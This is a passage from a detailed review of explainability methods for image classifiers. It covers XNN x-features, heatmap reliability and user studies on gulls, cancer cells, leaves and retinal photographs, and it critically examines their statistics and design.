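Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that extract concepts without human labels, using five concepts per class. The most faithful was a sparse autoencoder, which agreed with the network on 99.2 percent of images but still put about 20 percent of the probability on the wrong classes. One reason they give for the poor results is that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts give wrong scores on other images. The XNN was not among the seven. It was trained on 8,000 photographs of other species, which should protect it from this problem, but only a test that replaces all the logits could confirm that.

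These figures measure how closely the XNN reproduces the classifier's output, not how accurate either network is. On 30 randomly chosen species, VGG19 classified 88 percent of photographs correctly, and a faithful XNN has to reproduce its errors on the other 12 percent too. Attaching an XNN doesn't reduce accuracy, because the original network still makes the predictions. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that a classifier built from five x-features per species would reach 88 percent.

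### Closer to the image, the match breaks down

The close match on birds depends on where the XNN is attached. The successful XNNs read VGG19's first fully connected layer, near the end of the network, where the test error was 0.17. Qi and colleagues also tried five earlier layers, which still record where in the image each filter responded. The test error was 10.9 at the earliest, 5.8 at the fourth and 4.0 at the fifth, immediately before the fully connected layer. On training photographs the errors were between 2.6 and 4.1, so the XNNs on the earliest layers had largely failed to generalise.

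The researchers concluded that an XNN this inaccurate no longer explains the original network. The design of these XNNs may have contributed to the failure, because their filters combine information at only one position at a time. The method currently explains how the last few layers of VGG19 turn an already abstract summary of the photograph into a score, but not how the network gets from pixels to a feature such as golden feathers.

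Judging x-features by eye can be misleading, because they can look sensible even when the XNN reproduces the classifier poorly. In the same experiment on handwritten digits, an XNN attached to a small digit classifier was off by 2.0 on test images, much worse than the best bird XNNs. Yet its x-features for the digit 4 looked sensible. The most important one highlighted two vertical lines, and the next highlighted a horizontal line in the middle.

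### Several concepts in one x-feature

An x-feature that covers seven of a bird's 15 parts seems much less local than a concept like "red forehead". According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the article's reviewers criticized locality more than any other measure. Some doubted that a classifier relies on local regions at all, and others thought seven parts was too many.

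The number partly reflects how CUB divides up a bird. Six of the 15 parts are on the head, so an x-feature that covered only the head would count as covering six parts if its heatmap were even slightly blurred. Single units in the layer also cover about seven parts on average, which Qi and colleagues took to mean that their x-features were close to the limit of what this layer can separate. That is a reasonable defence of the training method, but it also means that a typical x-feature is no more local than the units it was meant to improve on.

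Locality also does not distinguish between two problems. The researchers averaged the shares over all photographs before computing the entropy, so an x-feature can score badly because it highlights many parts of every bird or because it highlights different parts of different birds. The downy woodpecker x-feature that highlights a red spot on males and stripes on females has the second problem. Qi and colleagues suspect that the red spot was the most informative mark, and that because females lack it, training added other marks to the same x-feature.

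The other measures would not reveal such a merger. An "A or B" feature, which is active whenever either concept is present, can match the logit exactly and change no labels, and its heatmaps need not overlap with those of any other x-feature. Only the locality score would be affected, and an x-feature that highlighted both A and B on every photograph would get the same score.

The naming study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues gives a better idea of how common such mixtures are. The annotators grouped the heatmaps without knowing which x-feature each one came from. The researchers then calculated purity, here the share of an x-feature's named heatmaps that belonged to its most common concept. Purity averaged between 48 and 58 percent, depending on the annotator. By species, it ranged from 37 percent for the common tern to 77 percent for the red-winged blackbird.

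Purity is lower for annotators who make finer distinctions, such as separating "eye" from "head". It also leaves out heatmaps that had no name. For most species, annotators couldn't name 20 to 40 percent of the heatmaps they saw, often because these highlighted the background or the edge of the photograph. Even a consistent name could be uninformative. For 88 percent of the black-capped vireos, one annotator's entire explanation was "eye".

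### Heatmaps that depend too little on the network

The overlap scores, the locality scores and the names the annotators chose all rely on Excitation Backprop, a heatmap method that the Oregon State group later found unreliable. This problem doesn't affect the logit errors and unchanged labels, which don't use heatmaps. A test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 helps explain the group's doubts. It replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't explain what those layers learned.

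Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that Excitation Backprop and several related methods produce heatmaps that barely depend on the later layers. This happens because the methods pass only positive credit backwards. Suppose a layer has two units, and each step back gives 60 percent of a unit's credit to the matching unit below and 40 percent to the other. If all the credit starts on the first unit, the split is 60 to 40 after one step, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Credit that starts on the second unit ends up split almost the same way. Without negative credit to counteract this, the starting point hardly matters after enough layers, and heatmaps for different classes look alike.

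Qi and colleagues used the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, which introduces negative credit at the first step. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes heatmaps more specific to a class, but they argue that the underlying problem remains and would return if the network had more fully connected layers. An XNN has such layers between the x-features and VGG19. The loss of information can't have been complete, because the heatmaps of different x-features would then have been nearly identical, and the measured overlap was well below that. But some of the overlap and of the spread over seven parts may come from the heatmap method rather than the x-features. This problem affects the comparison between training methods less, because all the methods used the same kind of heatmap.

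Later work explains why such heatmaps can look convincing anyway. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, analysed a group of methods that includes the same positive-only rule. They proved that in a very wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, the resulting map approximates the input image. People find such a map easy to interpret because it resembles the photograph. But the researchers argue that in a trained network, the maps do represent the input information that the network uses.

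Structure from the photograph can remain after the randomisation test scrambles the network, which keeps similarity scores misleadingly high. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the test but leaves out one common similarity score for this reason.

Qi and colleagues tested whether the heatmaps mark the parts of a photograph the network needs to identify a bird. In an earlier version of their article, they blacked out everything except the highlighted regions, filled the gaps with an algorithm that repairs damaged images, and gave the result to VGG19. Its accuracy on 30 species was 84.3 percent with the regions from the five x-features and 67.4 percent with those from a single heatmap. But five heatmaps can cover more of a photograph than one. In the journal version, they kept the same number of pixels in both conditions, and the advantage almost vanished. With 1,000 pixels, accuracy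 was 83.0 percent for the x-features and 82.6 percent for the single heatmap.

This matters most when a heatmap seems to reveal something unexpected. One x-feature for bedrooms highlighted rectangular shapes, such as the corners of picture frames and windows, and one for kitchens highlighted lamps. Qi and colleagues had expected beds and stoves, and they present these results as insights into the network. But frames and windows have strong edges, which such heatmaps tend to highlight anyway. Covering the frames and recomputing the bedroom logit would test more directly whether the network relies on them.

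## Sorting gulls and cancer cells with and without explanations

Qi and colleagues tested whether explanations help people looking at photographs, which logit errors and overlap scores don't measure. They asked people to sort pictures of gulls and of cancer cells into groups, with and without heatmaps. When people could see an XNN's x-features, they grouped the gulls much more like the network did. They sorted the cells nearly as well without any help.

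### Ten pictures at a time

The gulls belonged to four species from CUB-200-2011: the California, Herring, Slaty-backed and Western gull. The cell images came from the research in *The morphodynamics of 3D migrating cancer cells* (2018), which followed a highly invasive line of human breast cancer cells as they moved through collagen, the protein that gives tissue much of its structure. These cells change shape as they switch between ways of moving, and the switching helps them invade. Qi and colleagues used four of the shapes. Lamellipodial cells have a fan-shaped leading edge, and "actin edge" cells push out sharp protrusions, according to *Extracellular Matrix regulates the morphodynamics of 3D migrating cancer cells* (2020). Cells in the other two categories have blebs, rounded bulges in the membrane, which are hemispherical in one category and small in the other.

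The researchers selected 50 pictures from each category, 200 of gulls and 200 of cells in total. They trained one XNN for the gulls and one for the cells, each covering all four categories with seven x-features. The article doesn't report logit errors for these two XNNs, so the near-perfect match on single bird species may not hold for them.

Of the thirty people in the main study, about three quarters were 30 or younger, and about three quarters had never taken a course in AI. In each of three stages, they sorted one batch of ten gull pictures and one batch of ten cell pictures. In the unaided stage, they saw only the pictures. In another stage, they could also display one heatmap per picture, made by using Excitation Backprop to trace back from the network's output. The researchers told them that an "AI agent" used these heatmaps to distinguish the pictures.

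In the XNN stage, each picture came with seven heatmaps, one per x-feature. The contributions were printed above the heatmaps, in red if positive and blue if negative. Participants could switch any of the seven on or off and compare all the heatmaps of several pictures side by side.

Another study, with 14 other people, tested whether a different kind of heatmap would help more. They sorted pictures unaided and then with one heatmap from DeepLIFT, a method that scores each pixel by how much it moves the network's output away from the output for a reference image.

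### How well guessing would do

Qi and colleagues scored each sorted batch by its purity, which here is the share of pictures that belong to the majority category of the group a participant put them in. Suppose a batch contains three California, three Herring, two Slaty-backed and two Western gulls. A participant makes four groups:

- two California gulls and a Herring gull
- two Herring gulls and a Western gull
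- both Slaty-backed gulls
- a California gull and a Western gull

The majorities are 2, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 7 of the 10 pictures, so the purity is 70 percent. The participant doesn't need to know any species names.

Purity can't be close to zero, because even a group in which every gull is a different species has a "majority" of one. The article doesn't give a score for guessing, but we can calculate one by assuming that someone sorts this batch at random into groups of three, three, two and two. There are 120 possible groups of three. In 2 of them all three gulls are of the same species, in 58 exactly two are, and in 60 all three differ. The average majority is therefore (2 × 3 + 58 × 2 + 60 × 1) / 120, or about 1.52. Of the 45 possible pairs, 8 match, so the average majority in a pair is about 1.18. Two groups of each size give 2 × 1.52 + 2 × 1.18, or about 5.4 pictures out of ten,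 so the average purity from guessing is about 54 percent.

Most real batches would have been less evenly split than this one, because the researchers drew them at random. A batch with five gulls of one species is easier to score well on by luck. The same kind of guessing gives an average score of between 58 and 59 percent over random draws from the 200 photographs.

The number of groups matters more. Sorting the example batch at random into two groups of five would give a purity of 43 percent, while five pairs would give 59 percent. Ten groups of one picture each would give 100 percent without any skill. The article doesn't state how many groups participants could make. With four groups, the natural choice for four categories, guessing would give between 54 and 59 percent. If participants could choose the number, making more groups in a later stage would have raised their purity even if they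 understood the gulls no better.

### A gain of 16 points on gulls

These are the average purities:

| What participants saw | Gulls | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 56% | 75% |
| One heatmap (Excitation Backprop) | 62% | 69.6% |
| One heatmap (DeepLIFT, complementary study) | 57.8% | 69.2% |
| Seven x-features (XNN) | 72% | 79% |

People sorted the gulls about as well as they would have by guessing, assuming that they made four groups, both unaided and with the DeepLIFT heatmap. With the XNN, they reached 72 percent, roughly a third of the way from guessing to a perfect sort. That is a clear improvement, though they still sorted the gulls slightly worse than they sorted the cells unaided.

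Explanations raised scores on the gull task by 16 percentage points compared with no explanation. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports this gain as 28 percent, which is the increase relative to the starting score of 56. That paper also mentions five types of gull, but the original article names four species and describes a four-category network.

The difference between the XNN and the Excitation Backprop heatmap was statistically significant for both gulls and cells. On cells, the 4-point difference between the XNN and no explanation wasn't statistically significant. The article also calls the XNN's improvement on gulls significant, but it doesn't report p-values for any of the purity comparisons.

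A single heatmap seems to have made people slightly worse at sorting cells, by between 5 and 6 points with either method. The DeepLIFT figure comes from different people, so some of that difference may be due to who took part. Still, a misleading heatmap could plausibly lower accuracy. A participant who could already see that a cell had a fan-shaped edge might abandon a good rule because the heatmap highlighted something else. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which incorrect explanations lowered people's classification accuracy, especially among non-experts.

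### Confidence and preference

After each stage, participants rated how confident they were that they had grouped every picture correctly, on a seven-step scale from "zero" to "100%". On gulls, they were more confident with heatmaps than without, but about as confident with one heatmap as with seven. On cells, confidence was slightly higher with the XNN than with one heatmap (p = 0.083, above the usual 0.05 threshold).

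Qi and colleagues consider these ratings to be in line with how well people sorted the pictures, but this overstates the match for gulls. People did 10 points worse with one heatmap than with seven, yet felt about as sure of their answers, so measuring only confidence would have made the two explanations seem equally good.

At the end of the study, participants rated how well each of the two "AI agents" had distinguished the images, and they rated the XNN significantly higher (p = 0.0049). Both agents were explanations of the same classifier, so the ratings can't reflect a difference in how well it classified the images. The preference agreed with the purity scores, but people may have liked the XNN partly because it gave them more to look at, and the ratings alone can't show how much of the preference came from real help.

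### Agreement with the network

The researchers calculated purity from the network's predictions, not from the true species. If the network mistook a Herring gull for a Western gull, a participant who put that picture with the Herring gulls would lose a point. The scores therefore measure whether people group pictures as the network does. This is close to simulatability, although participants never had to say which species the network would choose.

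How much this differs from skill at identifying gulls depends on the network's accuracy on these pictures, which the article doesn't report. The difference may well have been small. CUB has only about 60 photographs of each species, and the study used 50 of them, so the network was probably trained on many of these photographs, and networks make few mistakes on pictures they were trained on. But that would be another problem, because the explanations would show how the network handles pictures from its training rather than new ones.

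The study also used few different pictures. To reduce random variation, the researchers drew five sets of ten pictures in advance and chose each participant's batches from these. The gull results therefore come from at most 50 photographs, and a few unusually easy or hard ones could have shifted the averages.

### Practice and the order of the stages

Everyone almost certainly completed the unaided stage first. The researchers randomised the order in which participants saw the XNN and the single heatmap, but they don't mention randomising when the unaided stage took place, and their example of a possible order starts with it. In the complementary study, everyone had to complete the unaided stage first, which the researchers said was to keep conditions close to those of the main study.

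So every participant had already sorted one batch of gulls before seeing the XNN, and about half had sorted two. Some of the 16 points may come from practice. The cell scores suggest that practice didn't help much, since they dropped from the unaided stage to the single-heatmap stage. However, a confusing heatmap could have hidden a gain from practice.

The XNN's advantage over a single heatmap is better evidence, because those two stages came in random order and practice should have helped both equally. The advantage was 10 percentage points on gulls and 9.4 on cells, or about one picture in ten. The Oregon State group later raised doubts about Excitation Backprop, but Qi and colleagues point out that these don't undermine the comparison, because both stages used the same heatmap method. The doubts do affect how the result should be interpreted, because a participant could sort well using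 a highlighted mark that the network ignores.

### Reading the numbers instead of the birds

The article attributes the gull result to the XNN "pointing out the exact features" that separate the birds, but it doesn't report what the seven gull x-features represented or whether participants could describe them. Birdwatchers tell these species apart partly by back shade and leg colour, so the researchers could have compared participants' descriptions with a field guide.

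Participants may not have needed to understand the x-features, because the numbers above the heatmaps could have been enough. The XNN computes its scores for the four species from the x-features, so pictures it assigns to the same species tend to have similar contributions. Suppose the first three contributions are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 for one gull, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 for another, and −0.2, 0 and 0.7 for a third. A participant could group the first two gulls together and put the third elsewhere without looking at the birds. The single heatmap offered no comparable set of numbers.

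This is an inference from the design, as the article doesn't report how participants reached their decisions. Testing another group with the numbers but not the heatmaps could settle the question. If that group also scored around 72 percent, visible features would explain little of the gain.

Heatmaps can reveal the class label too, since each one depends on what the network computed for that picture. For this reason, the user study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) showed participants explanations while they learned but not during the test. One of its tasks was also an image classification that untrained people would find hard.

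In the gull study, people could consult the heatmaps throughout the sorting, and nobody was then asked to sort a new batch without them. The result is therefore evidence that an XNN can help people while they use it, but not that they learned to recognise the gulls. Showing that they learned would require a test without the explanation, as in later studies with doctors.

The existing data might help show whether participants learned lasting features from the XNN. About half of them saw the XNN before the single heatmap. If they had learned such features, they should have done better in the single-heatmap stage than those who hadn't yet seen the XNN, but the article gives only the combined average for that stage. Such learning would also have raised some of the single-heatmap scores, making the XNN's measured advantage smaller than its real one.

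The seven heatmaps may have helped simply because switching between them takes time, so people looked at the gulls more carefully. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a control condition in which people receive something alongside the training images that should engage them as much as an explanation would. Each participant also took part in only one condition, which rules out carry-over between conditions. Qi and colleagues had no control for engagement except the single heatmap, which is only a partial control because it gives people less to explore.

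### Does help depend on difficulty?

Qi and colleagues conclude that an XNN can help people substantially on tasks they find very difficult, but only a little on more intuitive ones. They hadn't planned to compare a hard task with an easier one. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, they had expected the cells to be hard to classify for people without expertise in molecular biology, but people quickly learned to tell them apart.

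Participants' comments fit this account. One wrote that some cells "had dendritic outgrowths that made them obvious", while the gulls looked very similar. Participants rated the overall difficulty of the grouping at an average of only 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 7, even though their unaided gull groups were about as good as random ones.

The retrospective goes further and says that people did almost as well as the networks on cells, but the purity scores don't establish this. The scores are measured against the network's own predictions, so the network would score 100 percent, while unaided participants scored 75 percent. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the cells rather than the participants. *The morphodynamics of 3D migrating cancer cells* reports that a single cell can pass through several shapes in a short time, so some pictures may show a cell between two categories.

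Participants had less room to improve on cells, but that explains at most part of why the XNN helped less there. On gulls, the XNN raised scores by 16 of the 44 points that separated unaided participants from a perfect score, or 36 percent. On cells, it raised them by 4 of 25 points, or 16 percent.

The pattern disappears, though, when the XNN is compared with the single heatmap. The XNN removed 26 percent of the remaining shortfall on gulls and 31 percent on cells. The evidence that difficulty matters therefore comes from the comparison with no explanation, which is the one comparison that practice could have affected. It also comes from only two tasks, which differ in more than difficulty. The bird photographs and microscope images involve different networks, and the heatmaps may have been more accurate for one task than for the other.

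User studies from across the DARPA programme, with 12,700 participants in total, make the conclusion more credible. Turek summarises them in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. One of the main lessons he lists is that explanations improve people's performance only if the task is difficult enough. Another is that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation can hold people back, which might be why heatmaps didn't help people who could already sort the cells. The Oregon State team belonged to the programme, so the summary isn't fully independent of the gull study, but it covers far more people and other kinds of task.

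*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports a similar problem in research on images. In an earlier study, participants often classified images correctly even when the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places, which suggests that they recognised the objects without using the heatmaps. When people can recognise the objects unaided, they may score the same with a good explanation as with a bad one.

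The task must be hard for people at first but doable once someone shows them where to look, so the relevant differences must be visible to them. Gulls meet this condition, as the existence of field guides shows. The retrospective concludes that such tasks are hard to find because people learn new visual concepts so quickly. It suggests instead asking people to predict the outputs of networks with different levels of accuracy, so that their own skill at the task can't be mistaken for an understanding of the network.

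The retrospective also acknowledges that a study on a small part of a large dataset can make readers suspect that the researchers picked examples on which their method works. The gull study used four of the 200 species in CUB. The retrospective recommends following the practice of drug trials, in which promising small studies lead to larger ones and researchers also publish failures. But it notes that computer science discourages this, because a large study of an existing method doesn't count as new.

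## Later user studies: can people predict what the network will do?

Someone who can tell a husky from a wolf can usually predict the output of an accurate husky classifier, whether or not they understand how it works. Later studies therefore ask people to predict the network's output in cases where knowing the right answer doesn't help much.

One way to test whether people can predict the network's answer, rather than just name the object themselves, is to cover parts of a photograph. People can still see that it shows a goldfinch, but that doesn't tell them whether the network will recognise it. Another way is to use photographs that the network often misclassifies.

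### Covering parts of the picture

The Oregon State group took the first approach. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced the structured attention graph, a diagram that shows different sets of patches from which a network can recognise the same photograph. To find these sets, the method starts from the patches that a heatmap rates highest, adds one patch at a time and keeps the most promising combinations. It then picks three sets that overlap as little as possible and puts them at the top of the graph. Below each set, the graph shows how the network's confidence changes as patches are removed one by one.

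In one example, the network labelled a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart. Its confidence was more than 83 percent when a fence and its reflection were both visible, but only 52 percent when the fence alone was visible. A heatmap could highlight both regions, but it wouldn't show how much the reflection raised the network's confidence.

The main study had sixty engineering students in three groups, which used either the graphs, Grad-CAM, or I-GOS, the Oregon State team's own heatmap method. For each of ten photographs, participants saw two copies with different parts covered and predicted which copy the network would more confidently assign to the photograph's original class. They answered first without an explanation and then with one.

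Participants averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10 with the graph, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the group's retrospective, reports that the graph raised accuracy from 57 to 86 percent, while both heatmaps lowered it slightly but not significantly. The heatmap groups also answered each question twice, so answering twice doesn't explain the gain.

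However, participants could consult the graph while answering, and clicking on an answer highlighted the related parts of the graph. The covered copies weren't in the graph, but a participant could look for the closest match without understanding how the network works in general. The study also used photographs with several sufficient sets of patches, the kind a single heatmap describes worst. It shows that people can use a graph to predict how the network will respond to parts of one photograph, but it doesn't show that they could then predict the network's output on another.

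The graphs also took 70 percent more time to use than heatmaps. An earlier version took 140 percent more time than no explanation and, according to the retrospective, did not improve performance. Participants had spent much of that time matching the covered copies to the pictures in the graph. Adding arrows that pointed to the most similar pictures cut the time by 30 percent and raised accuracy from 66 to 86 percent.

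Whether the earlier version failed depends on what it is compared with. Shitole and colleagues tested a graph without the clickable aid on another group of students, who did worse than those with the full graph but significantly better than those with either heatmap. A score of 66 percent would fit that result, since it is well above the heatmap scores. However, it is only nine points above what people managed with no explanation.

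### Taking the explanation away before the test

Colin and colleagues removed the explanations before the test so that participants couldn't look up the answer. Participants studied five photographs, each with the network's output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for seven new photographs. They did this three times. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, and one group saw none. To check whether simply having more to look at would help, the researchers showed another group maps of visually conspicuous regions that had nothing to do with the network.

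There were three scenarios, with about 240 people in each:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow. It misclassified half of the photographs shown, so knowing about dogs was no help.
- **Leaves.** The network separated two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, whose leaves can't be told apart by shape. People had to notice details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
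- **Kit fox or red fox.** A standard ImageNet classifier often confuses these species, and it misclassified half of the photographs shown.

The researchers measured an explanation's utility by dividing the accuracy of people who had studied it by the accuracy of people who had seen no explanation. A utility of 1 means the explanation made no difference. The table gives the best result in each scenario, averaged over the three sessions, and results from a 2025 version of the test.

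| Scenario | Correct without explanations | Correct with the best explanation | Utility | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (2021) | 62% | 82% | 1.34 | yes |
| Leaves (2021) | 75% | 85% | 1.13 | yes |
| Kit fox or red fox (2021) | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | no |
| Husky or wolf (2025) | 68% | 85% | 1.25 | yes |
| Otter or beaver (2025) | 89% | 98% | 1.10 | no |
| Kit fox or red fox (2025) | 86% | 84% | 0.98 | no |

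The leaf scenario is the one that is hard for untrained people because they don't know the categories. Three of the six heatmap methods significantly raised accuracy there, to between 83 and 85 percent. Participants no longer had the heatmaps during the test, so they must have learned something that carried over to new leaves. The gull study couldn't show this.

Participants may have learned to recognise leaves from the two families without learning how the network told them apart. If the network was usually right, they would then have predicted its output well, even if they used different details. Colin and colleagues didn't try to control for prior knowledge in this scenario, because they didn't expect participants to be experts on leaves.

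No heatmap method was best on every task. Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves but gave no significant gain on leaves. The simplest method, which marks the pixels whose values most affect the network's score, did the reverse. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may be precise enough to highlight a snowy background but too blurred to show the veins of a leaf.

None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This correlation covers only three scenarios, but it suggests a limit for x-features too, since people also see those as heatmaps.

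### VisionLogic and an easier second scenario

The 2025 results come from *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The method measures how much each unit feeding the last layer contributes to the predicted class, then adds up these contributions, largest first, until the partial scores give the same prediction as the full network. The median number of units needed was one for ResNet-50 and three for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

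The method then blurs parts of the photograph until a chosen unit's activation drops past a threshold, and draws boxes around the parts that caused the drop. This checks that the unit depends on the marked region, which an ordinary heatmap doesn't do. But the researchers acknowledge that blurring can introduce unnatural patterns, so a drop doesn't always mean the region contained the relevant feature.

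Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people and kept the 465 who passed their checks. They compared VisionLogic against giving no explanation, maps of conspicuous regions, and ACE and CRAFT, two established methods that find concepts without human labels. VisionLogic significantly improved participants' predictions for huskies and wolves. ACE and CRAFT barely helped in any scenario, with utilities between 0.89 and 1.01.

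The leaf photographs were no longer available, so the researchers used images of otters and beavers instead. Participants without explanations already predicted the network's output correctly 84 percent of the time in the first session and 92 percent in the third, although the researchers describe this as a task where the network's strategy isn't obvious to untrained people. Their average was 89 percent, so even perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.12. VisionLogic reached 1.10, which was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.16). Only 18 people used VisionLogic in this scenario.

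The network's answers for the foxes were also much easier to predict than in the original test. People without explanations were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent in 2021, perhaps because the network misclassified fewer of the photographs. The 2025 study therefore supports VisionLogic as a way to reveal a biased classifier, but it doesn't show whether the method would help with categories as unfamiliar as the leaves.

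### Predicting a sparse autoencoder feature

Two user studies from 2026 tested how well people understand sparse autoencoder features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and analysed responses from 377 participants. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps showing where it responded, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images.

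Earlier studies usually showed two new images and asked which one activated the feature. The researchers found that people could do this partly by elimination. When they replaced the informative examples with ones that revealed almost nothing about the feature, participants still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for ResNet-50, compared with 50 percent by chance. People can't use elimination when the task is to click on a single image.

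People understood features better in models whose features responded to small, confined regions, with a correlation of 0.91 across only six models. This supports Qi and colleagues' preference for local x-features, which reviewers of their article had questioned. The models' accuracy at classifying images didn't significantly predict how well people understood their features.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) asked people to predict how strongly a feature would respond. Most participants correctly identified two features from example images as "branches" and "water", but their predictions for new images had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the true activations. A language model that read captions of the image patches reached 0.66 and 0.88. The study was small, with results from 16 people, but it suggests that someone can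 name a feature correctly and still predict its strength poorly. XNN explanations depend on that strength because they add up contributions.

Both studies tested predictions about individual features, not about a classifier's output. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to studying the output, but for text. Its participants spent 30 minutes exploring how features related to a news classifier's predictions and errors. The exercise was open-ended, so it didn't test whether they could predict the output.

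### Working with a model that explains itself

People often see a model's answer and have to decide whether to follow it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied this with concept bottleneck models in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. The models displayed the concepts they had detected, and some participants could intervene by changing a concept's value with a slider to see whether the model's answer changed.

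In the larger experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The concepts included the total value of the player's cards. The researchers used an accurate model and a less accurate one, which they had trained on cards with different designs for the aces and sevens. They scored each move against a strategy guide.

Concept explanations raised players' accuracy from 84.6 to 91.0 percent with the accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 percent with the other. Agreement with the models' suggestions also rose, from 79.8 to 84.5 percent and from 70.4 to 73.9 percent. The p-values were 0.042 for accuracy and 0.036 for agreement, but both come from one-tailed tests, which check only for an increase. In two-tailed tests, both would exceed the usual threshold of 0.05.

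Players agreed with the models on 86.7 percent of moves where they had intervened with the sliders, compared with 77.1 percent of other moves, but the difference in accuracy wasn't significant. Only 23 of the 52 players who could intervene ever did, and they chose when to do it, so the two groups of moves may have differed in other ways.

The other experiment involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis, with help from a model that was right on 70 percent of them. The participants were right 78 percent of the time. All of them had concept explanations and sliders, so the experiment can't show whether these helped.

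In earlier automated tests, replacing a bottleneck's mistaken concepts with the true ones improved its answers. When people made the changes, the concepts often became more accurate, but the model's answers mostly did not. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weighted concepts differently from the people using them. A readable list of concepts can therefore mislead people about how a model combines them.

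### Trust without understanding

The Oregon State group found that heatmaps can raise trust while leaving people's predictions no better, or even worse, but it gives no figures. In its retrospective, the group argues that people like attractive visualisations whether or not they are faithful.

The study of structured attention graphs found a similar problem with confidence. Participants who used heatmaps were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, so their confidence did not indicate when they understood the network. Those who used the graphs were more confident when they were right. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, even though its features ranked last on the clicking task and their descriptions of them agreed least.

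Agreement with a model's advice is a more direct sign of reliance, but it is hard to interpret. The dermatology participants agreed with their model on 81 percent of the photographs. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have agreed on about 61 percent. They may have followed some of its wrong suggestions, or the same photographs may have been difficult for both. Asking them to first diagnose the photographs without the model would have helped to separate these possibilities.

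Ratings of the explanations themselves were even less informative. Furby and colleagues gave the blackjack players a standard questionnaire about explanation quality. Players who used the accurate model without seeing any explanations gave an average rating of 0.74 out of 1, and the highest average for any group was 0.78.

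## Doctors who learned visual features found by networks

Doctors need to be right about their patients, whether or not they can predict a network's output. In two medical cases, researchers identified visible features that a network might be using, taught them to people, and checked those people's judgments against facts that didn't come from the network. In one, people judged a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In the other, pathologists looked for a warning sign in slides of colon tumours, and the researchers checked whether patients with the sign died sooner.

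The retina researchers studied heatmaps and altered photographs, and the cancer researchers sorted small pieces of slides into groups of similar images. Neither group used a sparse autoencoder or an XNN, but sparse autoencoders, like the methods they did use, produce pictures that somebody has to interpret. Someone has to describe what the pictures have in common, and others have to learn that description and apply it to new images without help. Both medical cases tested this last step, which the gull study left out.

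### A difference that eye specialists hadn't noticed

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, including the optic disc (a bright oval where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels that spread out from the disc, and the fovea (a small pit that gives the sharpest vision). *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier trained on about 174,000 such photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The classifier correctly identified the patient's sex in 86.5 percent of later photographs from the same study and 78.6 percent of 252 photographs from Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital. Clinicians knew of no features that distinguish men's retinas from women's.

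Many of the Moorfields patients had damage at the fovea. The classifier was right on 69 percent of their photographs, compared with 85 percent of photographs from patients without this damage. Korot and colleagues took this as a sign that the fovea matters for the classification, though a diseased eye may differ in other places too.

The task has no clinical use, because a doctor already knows the patient's sex, but it suits research on explanations. Hospitals have plenty of labelled photographs, and since nobody could do the task beforehand, people who improve at it can't be relying on what they already knew.

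### From heatmaps to fourteen hypotheses

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find features that people could learn. They first trained their own network, a version of VGG16, on 4,746 photographs. They included only healthy eyes, so that the network couldn't rely on diseases that are more common in one sex, and mirrored the photographs of right eyes to look like left eyes.

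They measured the network's performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, so random guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. An identical network trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.5 on both. An earlier network by Poplin and colleagues had reached 0.97 with about 540 times as many training photographs, so the Vancouver team was trying to learn from a fairly weak classifier.

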